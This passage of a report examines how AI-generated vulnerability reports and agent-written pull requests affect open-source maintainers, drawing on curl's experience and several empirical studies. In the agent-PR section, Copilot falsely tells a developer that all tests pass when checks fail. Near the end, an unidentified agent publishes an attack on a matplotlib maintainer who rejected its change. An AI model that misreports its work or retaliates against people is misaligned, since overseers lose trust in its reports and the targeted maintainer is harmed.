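Meanwhile, skilled people were getting very different results from AI. In an email of 17 October 2025, Stenberg described working through 809 possible problems that AISLE and another AI security firm, ZeroPath, had found in curl's code. About 15% were real, and the project fixed them. Although most were not, the team kept working with the two people behind the list to see how curl could improve further and whether the tools could become part of its regular work.

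### Bans, ridicule and the end of the money

The project tried several defences before it ended the bounty. In May 2025 it added a question to its HackerOne form asking whether the reporter had used AI, and warned that anyone who answered yes could expect further questions. The question relied on honest answers from the reporters least likely to give them. It would also have become useless, because by the autumn of 2026 every report curl received involved AI to some extent, including the good ones.

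Stenberg also threatened that May to ban anyone who submitted slop, but the reports kept coming, according to It's FOSS's *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026). HackerOne already lowered a user's reputation score when a project rejected their report. Stenberg thought only established users would care about the score, since a newcomer could open another account the following week. He called bans toothless for the same reason, and there seemed to be a thousand more senders for each one he removed.

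Public shaming was the harshest of these measures. The project published its rejected reports, and Stenberg kept a list of the worst, which had 21 entries by July 2025. Shaming deters people who have a reputation to protect, but Stenberg has noted that most reports come from strangers, many of them using pseudonyms. Quite a few senders also believed they were helping, and people who think the model has found a real flaw have no reason to expect ridicule, so it doesn't deter them.

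curl's experience is about as direct a test of Ostrom's graduated sanctions as open source has produced, and they failed, as one would expect with offenders who can return under new names.

Several people urged Stenberg to charge a small fee for each report, perhaps refundable if the report proved true. Senders would then have borne some of the burden they created, unlike Hardin's herders. He declined because international payments and disputed charges would have created more work, and the fee would have deterred some people with real findings. He also thought charging was hostile for an open project, though he did not rule it out permanently.

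The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. In its new notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Money can't be the whole explanation, because figures from HackerOne showed that other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had received about as many reports as before, or slightly fewer. Stenberg said he did not know why curl suffered more. One reason may be that curl is written in C. About half the entries on his list allege memory errors typical of C, in which a program reads or writes where it shouldn't. Textbooks and old advisories are full of these errors, and a model can produce a convincing account of one without having found anything. This explanation is a guess based on 21 titles.

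curl had no comparable trouble with pull requests. A proposed change has to pass about 200 automated test jobs before any maintainer needs to look at it, so bad code mostly eliminates itself. No such machinery existed for a written claim that the code was unsafe. A person had to read the claim, and usually several people did.

### The reversal of March 2026

Ending the bounty seemed to work at first. In an email of 12 February 2026, Stenberg reported fewer submissions, though some slop had already reached the new inbox on GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) complained that GitHub emailed out the full text of confidential reports, gave the team no private place to talk, and did not let it publish the invalid reports. On 1 March curl went back to taking reports on HackerOne, still without rewards.

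The reports changed after that. On 22 April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% identified real vulnerabilities, the same share as before the flood or slightly higher. A larger share than before also identified ordinary bugs. Nearly all the reports used AI.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
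|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | about 6 a month | 15.4% |
| January to early July 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| Two weeks to 27 December 2025 | 21 | 1 |
| March and April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | more than 1 a day | 12 flaws awaiting the next release |
| July 2026 | closed | – |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 November 2026, one batch from Anthropic | 45 | 5 (11%) |

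curl had ended its reward for reports at nearly the same time as AI tools improved. Removing the reward may well have driven off people who submitted anything a chatbot told them, but it can't explain why the number of good reports then rose so much. Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether others saw the same trend, and people from more than two dozen projects said yes, including Firefox, Python, Django and the Linux kernel. He called the poll unscientific, and people with a complaint are the most likely to answer. Still, those projects had not all just closed a bounty, so better models, used by more people who knew what they were doing, are the more likely cause.

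By 26 May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). A larger share of the reports were also true, which added to the team's work. The team can close a false report once someone has shown it to be false. For a true one, they have to judge how serious the flaw is, write a fix, search the code's history for the release that introduced it, and publish an advisory, discussing each step with the reporter. In early 2025, two reports a week, 5% of them true, gave the team one real flaw every ten weeks. Seven a week, 15% of them true, gives about one a week.

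The actual count was higher than that. By 26 May 2026, twelve confirmed flaws were waiting for the next release, and Stenberg put the number at eighteen in an email on 12 June. The release on 24 June fixed all eighteen, more than any earlier curl release. Four were of medium severity and the rest low, and one had been in the code since March 2001 (SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*).

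Stenberg's posts from these weeks are unusually personal. He normally works about fifty hours a week on curl and was now working more, spending almost every day on the queue. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He was anxious about his teammates, and wrote that he might soon have to cut back. He said the pressure was mainly mental, because nobody could force the maintainers to answer ("we certainly could ignore them all if we wanted"), but they felt responsible for what they had shipped. He asked companies that use curl to pay for support contracts so that the project could employ more people, but said he didn't expect much to come of it.

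In effect, companies, researchers and AI firms could all benefit from the maintainers' work for free. They could rely on the maintainers' conscience to keep that work going until someone fell ill or quit.

By November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 87 found through its paid bounty in almost seven years. Curl is safer as a result, and this is the clearest evidence in the case that AI can strengthen shared software. But the gain is smaller than the count suggests, because almost all the flaws were minor.

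### A month without reports

On 15 June, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August, and would not read any sent by email. Ordinary bug reports and pull requests would stay open, and the next release was delayed by two weeks to leave time for the backlog. Stenberg said the team would read about any emergencies in August, but customers with a paid contract would still get full service.

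The one formal obstacle to the break was that curl assigns its own CVE numbers, and the rules for bodies that do so require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws. When somebody reminded Stenberg of this beforehand, he answered that the organisation above curl in the CVE system could assign a number in the worst case, and nobody ever needed one.

Stenberg called the break "possibly our best project decision in a long while" (Stenberg 2026, *What the bliss taught us*). Within days his colleagues said they felt relieved. They reviewed waiting pull requests, went back to neglected parts of the code, and took some holiday. One vulnerability report came to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. Several other projects also took a break.

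No company bought a support contract to be covered during the month. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. He may be right, but a large firm can hardly approve a new supplier in two weeks, and many firms that ship curl may never have heard about the pause. Free riding could also explain the lack of sales.

Most of the reports that the team feared would be waiting in August did not appear. The first came half an hour after reopening. Seven arrived in the first week, of which one was a real flaw of low severity, and Stenberg described the rate after that as rather low in his weekly emails of August 2026. He banned one sender of old-fashioned slop in the second week. At June's pace, more than thirty reports would have arrived during the closed month. The finders may have turned to other projects, where Stenberg saw no slowdown, or the big June release may have already fixed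 many of the flaws they would have reported. Either way, the shortfall suggests that some of these reports depend more on how easy they are to submit than on any need of curl's users.

The pause could have delayed the report of a serious flaw. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could in principle let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. curl rated its severity high, its first such rating since October 2023. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. Stenberg (2026) announced the early release a week ahead in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and withheld the details until it was out. An attack would have needed so many conditions at once that a crash was the most likely result. Had Tong found the flaw in early July, the report would have gone unread for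 a month unless it came through a paying customer. Stenberg had thought the risk of a serious flaw turning up during the pause was minimal, and none did in the only pause so far.

### Minor flaws in public

By autumn, all the key maintainers were overloaded again. Stenberg would have liked to dismiss low-severity flaws altogether, but the CVE system has an appeals process. If curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, someone else can assign one, and the project then has to deal with a record it did not write.

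So the maintainers made two changes. First, they raised the bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Many recent reports describe strange sequences of libcurl options that no real program would use, or mistakes so visible that any developer would notice them at once. The team now treats more of these as plain bugs. They still need fixing, but they don't need an advisory, a search through the code's history or a CVE number, and they don't trigger alerts in companies' security scanners.

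A tired team has an interest in deciding that a flaw isn't serious. The other change partly guards against this. Since 26 October 2026, anyone who finds a flaw of low or medium severity has to report it as a public issue on GitHub. Only flaws rated high or critical stay private, though a reporter who is unsure can still use the private channel. The team puts one label on each public report while assessing it and another after deciding. Anyone may object, and the team will reconsider if given a good argument. This is close to Ostrom's easy ways of settling disputes, and it lets outsiders monitor the maintainers as well as the reverse.

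Stenberg hoped that handling reports in public would spread the work among more people, though he did not claim it would reduce the work per report. He had noticed that whenever curl announced a batch of flaws and fixes, researchers immediately used AI tools to check the fixes for anything the team had missed. Public handling would let them do this before the release, when their findings could still improve it. Linux distributions could also prepare their updates earlier.

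This leaves users more exposed. The old procedure kept the description of a flaw private until the release that fixed it. Attackers can now read it on the day it arrives, often with a working demonstration attached, while most users have to wait for a release that may be eight weeks away and then for their supplier to pass it on. Stenberg conceded that attackers would gain a "slightly longer window", which seems an understatement for a flaw reported just after a release. His better argument is that secrecy had already lost much of its value, because anyone with the same tools can find the same minor flaws, and the large number of near-identical reports shows that many people do. That is true of flaws that are easy to find, but publishing one that only a single careful researcher would have noticed gives attackers new information.

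He thought it very unlikely that someone would accidentally publish a serious flaw, because reporters hardly ever understate their findings. They overstate them, as happened the next month.

### What Anthropic's models found in curl

Anthropic's tools have scanned curl's code more than once, and the results seem to contradict each other. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model it considered so good at finding security flaws that it gave access only to selected organisations. The curl project was supposed to get access through the Linux Foundation but never did. Someone who had access ran the scan instead and sent the curl team the results on 6 May.

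The Mythos report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the team agreed with one, of low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs clearly, with hardly any false alarms. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) compared this with the tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. He called the excitement over Mythos mainly marketing, but acknowledged that the earlier tools had already found the easy bugs and that results from one project prove little.

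Later findings have complicated that verdict. The June release fixed seventeen more flaws, at least some of which were years old when the scan ran, so the scan's short list of findings did not mean that curl was nearly free of flaws. One pass of a strong model missed flaws that many people, using different tools and instructions, found in the following weeks. A single scan is therefore weak evidence that code is safe, whichever model runs it. The scan's report also counted no memory errors. The serious flaw of September was a memory error, though the faulty code may have entered curl after May.

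Anthropic found September's flaw with OSS-Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities at the company's expense. Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, signed the project up at the end of October. Early on 5 November an automated email reported 45 security vulnerabilities in curl. The scanner rated one medium severity and the rest low. It also reported 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet examined when Stenberg wrote about the batch. Every finding came with its own report and a program to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested patch. Stenberg entered the 45 claims as public issues over several days to avoid overwhelming his colleagues.

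This is what the maintainers decided, as Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, set it out:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in the batch. It had found something that needed fixing in 41 cases, a remarkable result for code that people have been checking for decades, but only five were vulnerabilities. This is partly because the team had raised its bar, and it would have accepted a few more as vulnerabilities earlier in the year. About 43% of other reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs.

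Maintainers put vulnerabilities ahead of everything else. They would have welcomed thirty-six bugs in the normal queue, but because these were filed as security reports, each needed an urgent assessment, and the team worked "fiercely" on them for days. Stenberg observed that AI tools tend to find faults that no user has ever met, whereas a person who reports a bug has usually run into it.

A few of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the long report and then write the repair. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg published his account. The finding that he called completely wrong described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and its patch would have replaced that behaviour with an inferior method, creating the vulnerability that the finding warned of. A project that merged such patches automatically would have gained some forty improvements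 and one new security hole, without knowing which patch was the harmful one. In this batch, people were needed more to judge the findings than to write code.

Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. That is reasonable judging by the November batch alone, but only weeks earlier the same service had found curl's worst flaw in three years. Maintainers can't get the serious findings without the trivial ones unless the scanner becomes much better at ranking them. Better ranking would probably help curl more than finding more bugs.

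AI does add to curl's review capacity through two tools, GitHub's Copilot and Augment Code, which review the project's pull requests. They regularly find problems that the developers fix before merging. Human reviewers still read every change. The tools comment while the author is still working on the change, so the person best placed to deal with the comments handles them.

### Accurate reports that take too long to read

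People who object to AI on principle often tell Stenberg to ignore the slop. He answers that these reports aren't slop, because most are correct. A real flaw endangers users no matter how someone found it, and ignoring it would betray them. He also has customers whose contracts entitle them to secure releases.

Stenberg's case against ignoring the reports is sound. Whether they count as slop depends on the definition. Stenberg uses the word for content that is wrong or misleading. Baltes and colleagues' definition depends on the effort of checking, which an accurate report can also require. Stenberg himself gives evidence of this in an email of 27 December 2025, which mentions a 736-line report that could have been much shorter. If a line held ten words, reading it once would take half an hour, and three or four people read each report. Almost a year later he was still complaining that reports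 were repetitive and hundreds of lines long.

A team can reject a false report without hurting anyone, but it has to read a long true one to the end because the flaw could be described anywhere in it. Having another AI shorten the reports may help with sorting. But anyone who relies on the summary is trusting one AI's account of another's claim, and a summary of the finding that had curl's behaviour backwards would probably have been clear too.

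Stenberg prefers to make the sender do the work. In his guide for reporters, he asks for a short first paragraph, written by a person, that explains the problem and the harm it can do. He argues that anyone who can't write it doesn't yet understand the flaw and should study it further. He also asks for a program that triggers the problem and, if possible, a patch, even one that is only 80% right. This resembles the evidence that Baltes and colleagues would require of contributors, and an agent can supply all of it. The paragraph is the weakest check against a sender determined to cheat, but it may be the most useful one for the many who mean well, because it takes them ten minutes and can save the team an hour.

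### A project with no heir

Stenberg calls himself curl's benevolent dictator for life, a common half-joking term for a founder who has the last word. He turns 56 at the end of 2026 and hopes to continue for decades. He has no deputy or succession plan and opposes making one. "You don't need me", he wrote in November. He argues that everything about curl is written down except a few passwords, so the others could work out how to carry on if a truck ran him over.

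This view has some merit. curl does not depend on one exhausted man, as xz did. It has long had eight core maintainers besides its lead, and the September release contained work by 43 authors, 29 of them new to the project. Because curl has no official heir, an impostor also has no single position to work towards, though anyone who can merge changes could still do harm.

But documents can't do the work that filled Stenberg's days in May. A successor can learn from them how to trace a flaw to its origin, but not who will spend fifty hours a week doing it, or who decides when the remaining maintainers disagree over a severity rating. Stenberg makes much the same point when he dismisses the AI-written copies of curl in the programming language Rust, whose makers, he says, have the code but not the community that keeps improving it. His successors would inherit that community, but they would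 still need to find time for the work.

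## Agent pull requests on GitHub: what happens to them and who reviews them

curl's automated tests spare its maintainers most bad pull requests. The picture across the rest of GitHub is less clear. Researchers have collected agent-written pull requests by the hundred thousand and disagree about how many of them anyone reads. Part of the disagreement comes from how each team decided that AI had written a change. Some went by a maintainer's complaint, others by traces that an agent left in the request, and one team went by the calendar year alone.

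### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, relied on maintainers to decide which pull requests were AI slop. Annoyed maintainers often rename or label such pull requests, so the researchers searched titles and labels in 10,000 popular, long-running projects for "slop", "ai spam" and similar terms. One of them read all 1,959 matches and removed 173 false ones, such as those from projects where the search term meant something else, leaving 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 senders.

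The oldest flagged request dates from July 2024. The monthly count stayed at five or fewer until September 2025, reached 62 in January 2026 and peaked at 342 in May. It was almost as high in June and July, when the data end. Some of the rise may reflect a change in vocabulary, since "slop" became a popular word during the same period. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged requests, and half of those had four or fewer. Two Python libraries received 42% of the total. Hugging Face's Transformers, for running AI models, had 454, and Click, for building command-line tools, had 291. The true number is higher, because the search misses bad requests that maintainers closed without using one of the terms.

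Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 requests (0.6%) and closed half of the rejected ones within about six and a half hours. Raskin and colleagues compare this with a 2014 study of 166,884 pull requests, in which maintainers merged 85%. The difference in merge rates is of limited use because maintainers mostly attach the label to requests they are turning down. Size is a more useful comparison. The median request in both samples had one commit and changed two files, so a maintainer can't usually recognise slop by its size.

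In just 13.9% of the requests, the sender said at the outset that they had used AI, and in another 1.6% the sender admitted it after a maintainer asked. Two-thirds of the requests linked to an existing issue, an entry in the project's public list of bugs and requested features, so most appeared to address a known problem.

The researchers also sorted the reasons that maintainers gave. One request could have several, and these were the most common:

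| Maintainer's reason | All 76 projects | Without Transformers and Click |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's rules on AI | 141 | 90 |
| Change makes no sense | 122 | 99 |
| Looks AI-written | 117 | 79 |
| Change has no value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other rules for contributors | 88 | 87 |
| Sender's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicates an open request | 76 | 48 |
| No evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
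| Does not fix the problem | 64 | 56 |
| Fails to build | 42 | 40 |

Maintainers closed or marked 439 of the requests without giving a reason. That is about a quarter of them, although the paper's abstract says most. Two projects, Transformers and Click, account for 339 of the 439. In the other 74 projects, maintainers gave no reason for about one request in ten. Raskin and colleagues suspect fatigue, which is plausible for people who have seen hundreds of these requests, though the two projects may also have a policy of not replying. Either way, a newcomer who sent a poor change in good faith doesn't learn why it was refused.

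In 117 cases the maintainer said only, in effect, that the change looked like AI. Nobody knows how often that impression is wrong. Senders protested about 4% of the flags or closures. This is weak evidence that maintainers usually judge correctly, because newcomers who are wrongly accused may just leave.

### Insiders and strangers

For *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) collected 9,427 closed pull requests that four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor) had produced by 1 August 2025. The requests came from 1,391 projects with at least 100 stars, the bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. The researchers ranked the developers behind the requests by how many of their project's pull requests they had written or reviewed, and called the top fifth core developers and the rest peripheral.

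Tests and documentation made up 43% of core developers' accepted agent pull requests, while peripheral developers divided theirs almost evenly between features, bug fixes, tests and documentation. Projects accepted 72 to 73% of requests from both groups. Core developers' accepted changes went into the main branch, the version from which a project normally makes its releases, 86% of the time, compared with 78% for peripheral developers. Core developers also left more review comments and edited the agent's code slightly more often (28% compared with 24%). Peripheral developers merged 19% of their agents' changes without running any automated checks, compared with 11% for core developers.

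In one Microsoft project, a peripheral developer asked Copilot to move a set of interface tests to a new form. The project's checks failed, and Copilot incorrectly replied that all the tests now passed. After several more rounds, the developer accepted the change with two checks still failing.

These peripheral developers already had ties to their projects, however. The developer who had given the agent its task also merged the result in 93% of all accepted requests and in 92% of those from peripheral developers, so nearly all the peripheral developers must have had the right to merge. Cynthia and colleagues had also excluded anyone with no pull requests from before 2025. Their comparison is therefore between busy and less busy insiders, and it provides little evidence about the outside contributors who flood projects with slop.

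The best evidence on outsiders comes from *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1.2 million pull requests from 294 well-known projects, excluding those from bot accounts. The study did not try to detect AI. It fitted a statistical model to data from 2023 and 2024, then compared the model's forecast for 2025 with what happened. The model predicted that projects would merge about half of the pull requests from one-time contributors, people who sent a project exactly one pull request or issue. Projects merged about 40%, a relative shortfall of 18%. For repeat contributors, the merge rate was only 3% below forecast.

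Whether someone counts as a one-time contributor depends partly on the outcome of their first request, since people whose first request fails are less likely to send another. That was just as true in 2023, so it can't easily explain a fall in 2025. The cause of the fall is less certain, because the method attributes any change in 2025 to AI, including changes that a poor job market or a new fashion among students might have caused.

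In the projects studied, at least, most of the extra work in 2025 came from people the maintainers already knew. Pull requests ran 6.8% above forecast, about 520 extra a week. One-time contributors sent only about 25 of those, and regular contributors sent the rest. At Kibana, a data-display tool from Elastic, the weekly average rose from 364 to 545, an increase about a third as large as the whole excess. These figures don't fit the paper's title very well, since a DDoS is an attack that overwhelms a server with traffic from many sources.

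Outside contributors may matter more as future maintainers than for their effect on workload. Afroz and colleagues also read a mailing list for people who mentor newcomers to open source. One mentor recalled being able to see from a newcomer's patch what its author had misunderstood, and so what to teach, but wrote that "now these gaps are smeared by LLM".

### Merge rates in the large collections

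Much of the research on agent pull requests draws on *AIDev* (2026), a public collection of 932,791 of them from 116,211 repositories. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), agent pull requests are identified by the agent's own GitHub account, a label that the agent's platform adds, or a note of non-human authorship in the commit. Researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596 requests to 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars.

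OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the requests in that part, about 65%, and Claude Code wrote 459. Codex came out in May 2025 and the collection ends on 1 August, so AIDev's merge rate for "agents" is largely Codex's merge rate in its first eleven weeks. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), the 404 projects with ten or more agent requests received 83% of the total. The habits of those projects therefore largely determine the averages.

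*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that 43% of the requests added features, 24% fixed bugs and 12% changed documentation. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that maintainers of AIDev projects with at least 500 stars had merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed requests, or 61%. The rate was 72% in Cynthia and colleagues' sample, which included only developers with a record from before the agents arrived. A higher rate is expected for such developers because they probably know better what their projects will accept.

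*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons in which popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. One comparison matched Claude Code's requests with human-written ones by the same people to the same projects, and the agent's were still merged less often. Differences between people who use agents and people who don't can't explain that result, although people may give agents different tasks from those they do themselves. Annotators who read rejected agent requests found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or they broke the build or the tests. Larger changes were merged less often, whichever agent wrote them.

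Datasets that followed AIDev have a more even mix of agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese and colleagues, 2026) covers 114,134 pull requests from 391 Java projects. Of these, 18,375 showed signs of agent support, and Codex, Copilot and Claude Code each accounted for between 5,000 and 7,100. Agent pull requests became common in this dataset only from mid-2025, and projects merged 40% of them in its last two months.

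### Who reads the change before it goes in

In the Java collection, the median agent-supported pull request took 36 minutes to merge and the median human one took 9.7 hours, although the agents' changes were larger (93 lines against 52). The projects are mostly tiny, with a median of three stars and three people who have ever sent a pull request. A second person could hardly notice, read and approve a change in 36 minutes, so whoever asked the agent for the change probably merged it in most cases.

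In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the merged agent pull requests in their sample from mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests that people wrote. They think developers were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked but became less so.

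They also cite an opposite result from Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more of the agents' work and commented less over time. Both findings could be true. Individual reviewers may relax with practice while agents spread from hobby projects with little or no review to larger ones with strict rules. The overall share of reviewed pull requests would then rise even though each reviewer had become less careful.

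The answer also depends on whether researchers count the developer who invoked the agent as a reviewer or as the author. Suppose a maintainer asks Codex for a repair, reads the result and merges it. The change has had a human review if Codex counts as the author, but not if the maintainer does and Codex is a tool. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice determines whether agents' requests get more or less independent review than people's. When the developer counts as the author, 40.1% of agents' requests were examined only by that developer, compared with 21.5% of human requests examined only by their author.

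The stricter count is better for judging a project's safety, because the person who asked for a change wants it to work and may read it less sceptically than a colleague would. It is a little unfair to projects with one maintainer, whose own code never had a second reader. When an agent writes the code, the maintainer at least reviews code they didn't write. They can also still be held accountable, since they merged the change under their own name. A larger project that works this way loses review by a colleague who might have rejected the change.

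Bots increasingly review agents' pull requests. In the AIDev projects with at least 500 stars, 1,249 of the 11,048 closed agent requests (11%) had no human comment, and the researchers classed them as reviewed by bots alone. That figure is probably a little high, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarises comparisons in which bot reviewers appeared more often on agents' requests than on people's. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes AI review of agent-written code as increasingly common. When Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, 48% said they were likely to use an AI reviewer as a first filter, while 73% favoured tightening the ordinary automated tests.

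### Whether AI adds to maintainers' reviewing

Counting reviews can't show the effect of AI, because busy projects may adopt it sooner. Two studies of GitHub Copilot tried to avoid this problem by comparing people who received a new feature with similar people who did not.

GitHub's preview of Copilot, released in June 2021, only suggested code as a programmer typed, and it supported five languages, including Python and JavaScript. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's open-source projects in those languages with its projects in others, such as Java and C#, for a year before and a year after the release. Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests. The least active quarter of contributors sent 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter,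 whom the paper calls core, reviewed 6.5% more and made 19% fewer commits. Each pull request also needed 2.4% more revision before it could be merged.

The paper's title claims more than these numbers support. For the average core contributor, the paper estimates about ten more reviews a year, 164 fewer commits and nine fewer pull requests. Ten reviews can't have taken as much time as 164 commits, and some of the fall may come from people recording the same work in fewer commits. The study also had no data on who used Copilot. It is good evidence that newcomers wrote more and core contributors reviewed a little more, but weaker evidence that core contributors became less productive. The results are also dated, because the tool studied completed lines of code and could not open a pull request.

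The newer study, *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026), examines the version of Copilot that GitHub introduced in February 2025 to comment on pull requests. It followed 689 maintainers who began to receive Copilot's reviews and 1,902 who never did, in 3,937 Python projects, until February 2026. Maintainers with the AI reviewer handled about 10% more pull requests. Requests from people's accounts jumped in the first month, then fell back and ended below those of the comparison group, while requests from bot accounts kept rising. At any given moment, an open human request with a Copilot review was about 4% more likely to merge than one without. Among bot requests, those with a Copilot review were about 21% less likely to merge.

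Most of these bots are older programs that follow fixed rules, such as proposing an update whenever a library releases a new version, rather than coding agents. Agents' own accounts sent only 1.7% of the pull requests in the sample. Agent-written code that a person submitted under their own name counts as human, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether agents' work takes longer to merge.

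Xu, Medappa and Tunc's main result, 10% more requests, is also hard to interpret as a burden. Maintainers chose whether to use the AI reviewer once GitHub made it available, and those expecting a busy spring had more reason to turn it on. A further check allowed for maintainers who used the reviewer on and off, but it adds little because the reported standard error for human requests is larger than the estimated effect. Above all, the study counted requests, and neither it nor the other studies measured the time maintainers spent on them. If the AI reviewer cut the time per request by a little over 9%, 10% more requests would take no extra time.

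An increase in output may not last. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), open-source developers who adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, produced more commits and lines of code at first, but the gain faded within a few months.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Tests answer only some of a reviewer's questions about a patch. The clearest evidence on the rest comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. An agent writes a fix for each problem, and the benchmark runs tests to check whether it works. METR hired four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to judge 296 AI-written patches, without telling them who or what had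 written each one.

The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. To estimate strictness, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the same projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the grader's. The adjustment is rough because, with only 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

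The conditions were unlike a real review. Each agent had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, could not respond to criticism. The maintainers had no working test system, and the problems were old. METR did not claim to have found a limit on what the models could do, and suggested that better instructions might resolve many of the maintainers' objections.

The share of one half describes older models. The newest in the test was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the others went back to mid-2024. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many repairs that would once have failed the tests began to pass them, and maintainers then objected only to the quality of their code, such as its wordiness or its disregard for the project's conventions. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, which the grader can't measure. A maintainer who relied on tests alone wouldn't have noticed the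 quality problems.

The result for the human patches is less likely to go out of date. The maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. Whether code is fit to merge depends partly on who reviews it and when, and this was true before AI wrote any of it. That is a reason for caution about pull requests that maintainers flagged because they looked AI-generated.

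### What hidden AI use and newer models change

AIDev and the collections that followed it contain pull requests in which the agent left a trace. The slop study suggests that many senders prefer not to mention AI, since only about one flagged request in seven disclosed it at the start. Much of the worst work is therefore probably missing from these collections, and their merge rates of 60 to 70% describe the more open use of agents. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that AIDev also doesn't separate requests that an agent sent by itself from those that a person directed. Comparisons with people are shaky too. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) notes that AIDev took its agent requests from projects with at least 100 stars and its human ones from projects with at least 500.

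Undisclosed AI use does not undermine the finding that one-time contributors' merge rate fell, because Afroz and colleagues counted every pull request from a human account, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The finding applies only to popular projects, which attract the most outside contributors. All 294 projects had at least 5,000 stars and came from a directory that points newcomers to beginners' tasks. A small library with one maintainer may never have had any one-time contributors.

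Agents' pull requests merge faster than people's both in the tiny Java projects and in the broader sample that Agarwal and colleagues studied, so project size doesn't explain the difference. Faster merging is weak evidence of quality, because insiders so often merge what their own agents wrote. The disadvantage of large changes is even better supported. It appeared for every agent in AIDev, and in the Copilot reviewer study the AI's comments sped up small changes more than large ones. A contributor who wants an agent's work merged should therefore probably keep it small.

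Merge rates from the summer of 2025 are a poor guide to agents at the end of 2026, which write better code. Better models won't necessarily end the complaints, though. In the slop study, about 310 of the reasons that maintainers gave concerned faults in the code itself, such as a failed build, an incorrect fix or a change that made no sense. More than 700 concerned problems that correct code would not have solved: the change duplicated someone else's, nobody wanted it, or its sender had broken the project's rules or looked untrustworthy. An agent can read a project's rules and search its open requests before submitting anything, but the person running it has to want it to, and many of these senders had not mentioned that they were using an agent.

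## The Linux kernel and matplotlib: who answers for machine-written code

Many people who send agent-written changes do not say so, and a maintainer who merges one may not know whether anyone has read it. The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, requires a person to certify every change. By contrast, in February 2026 matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, received a change from an agent whose owner nobody could identify. The agent then published an attack on the maintainer who refused the change.

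### How a change gets into the kernel

The Linux kernel controls a computer's hardware and shares it among programs. It runs on most of the world's servers and, as part of Android, on most phones. Developers propose changes by emailing patches, which serve the same purpose as pull requests on GitHub. They send each patch to a public mailing list and to the maintainers of the part of the kernel, or subsystem, that it changes. A file in the code lists the maintainers of each subsystem.

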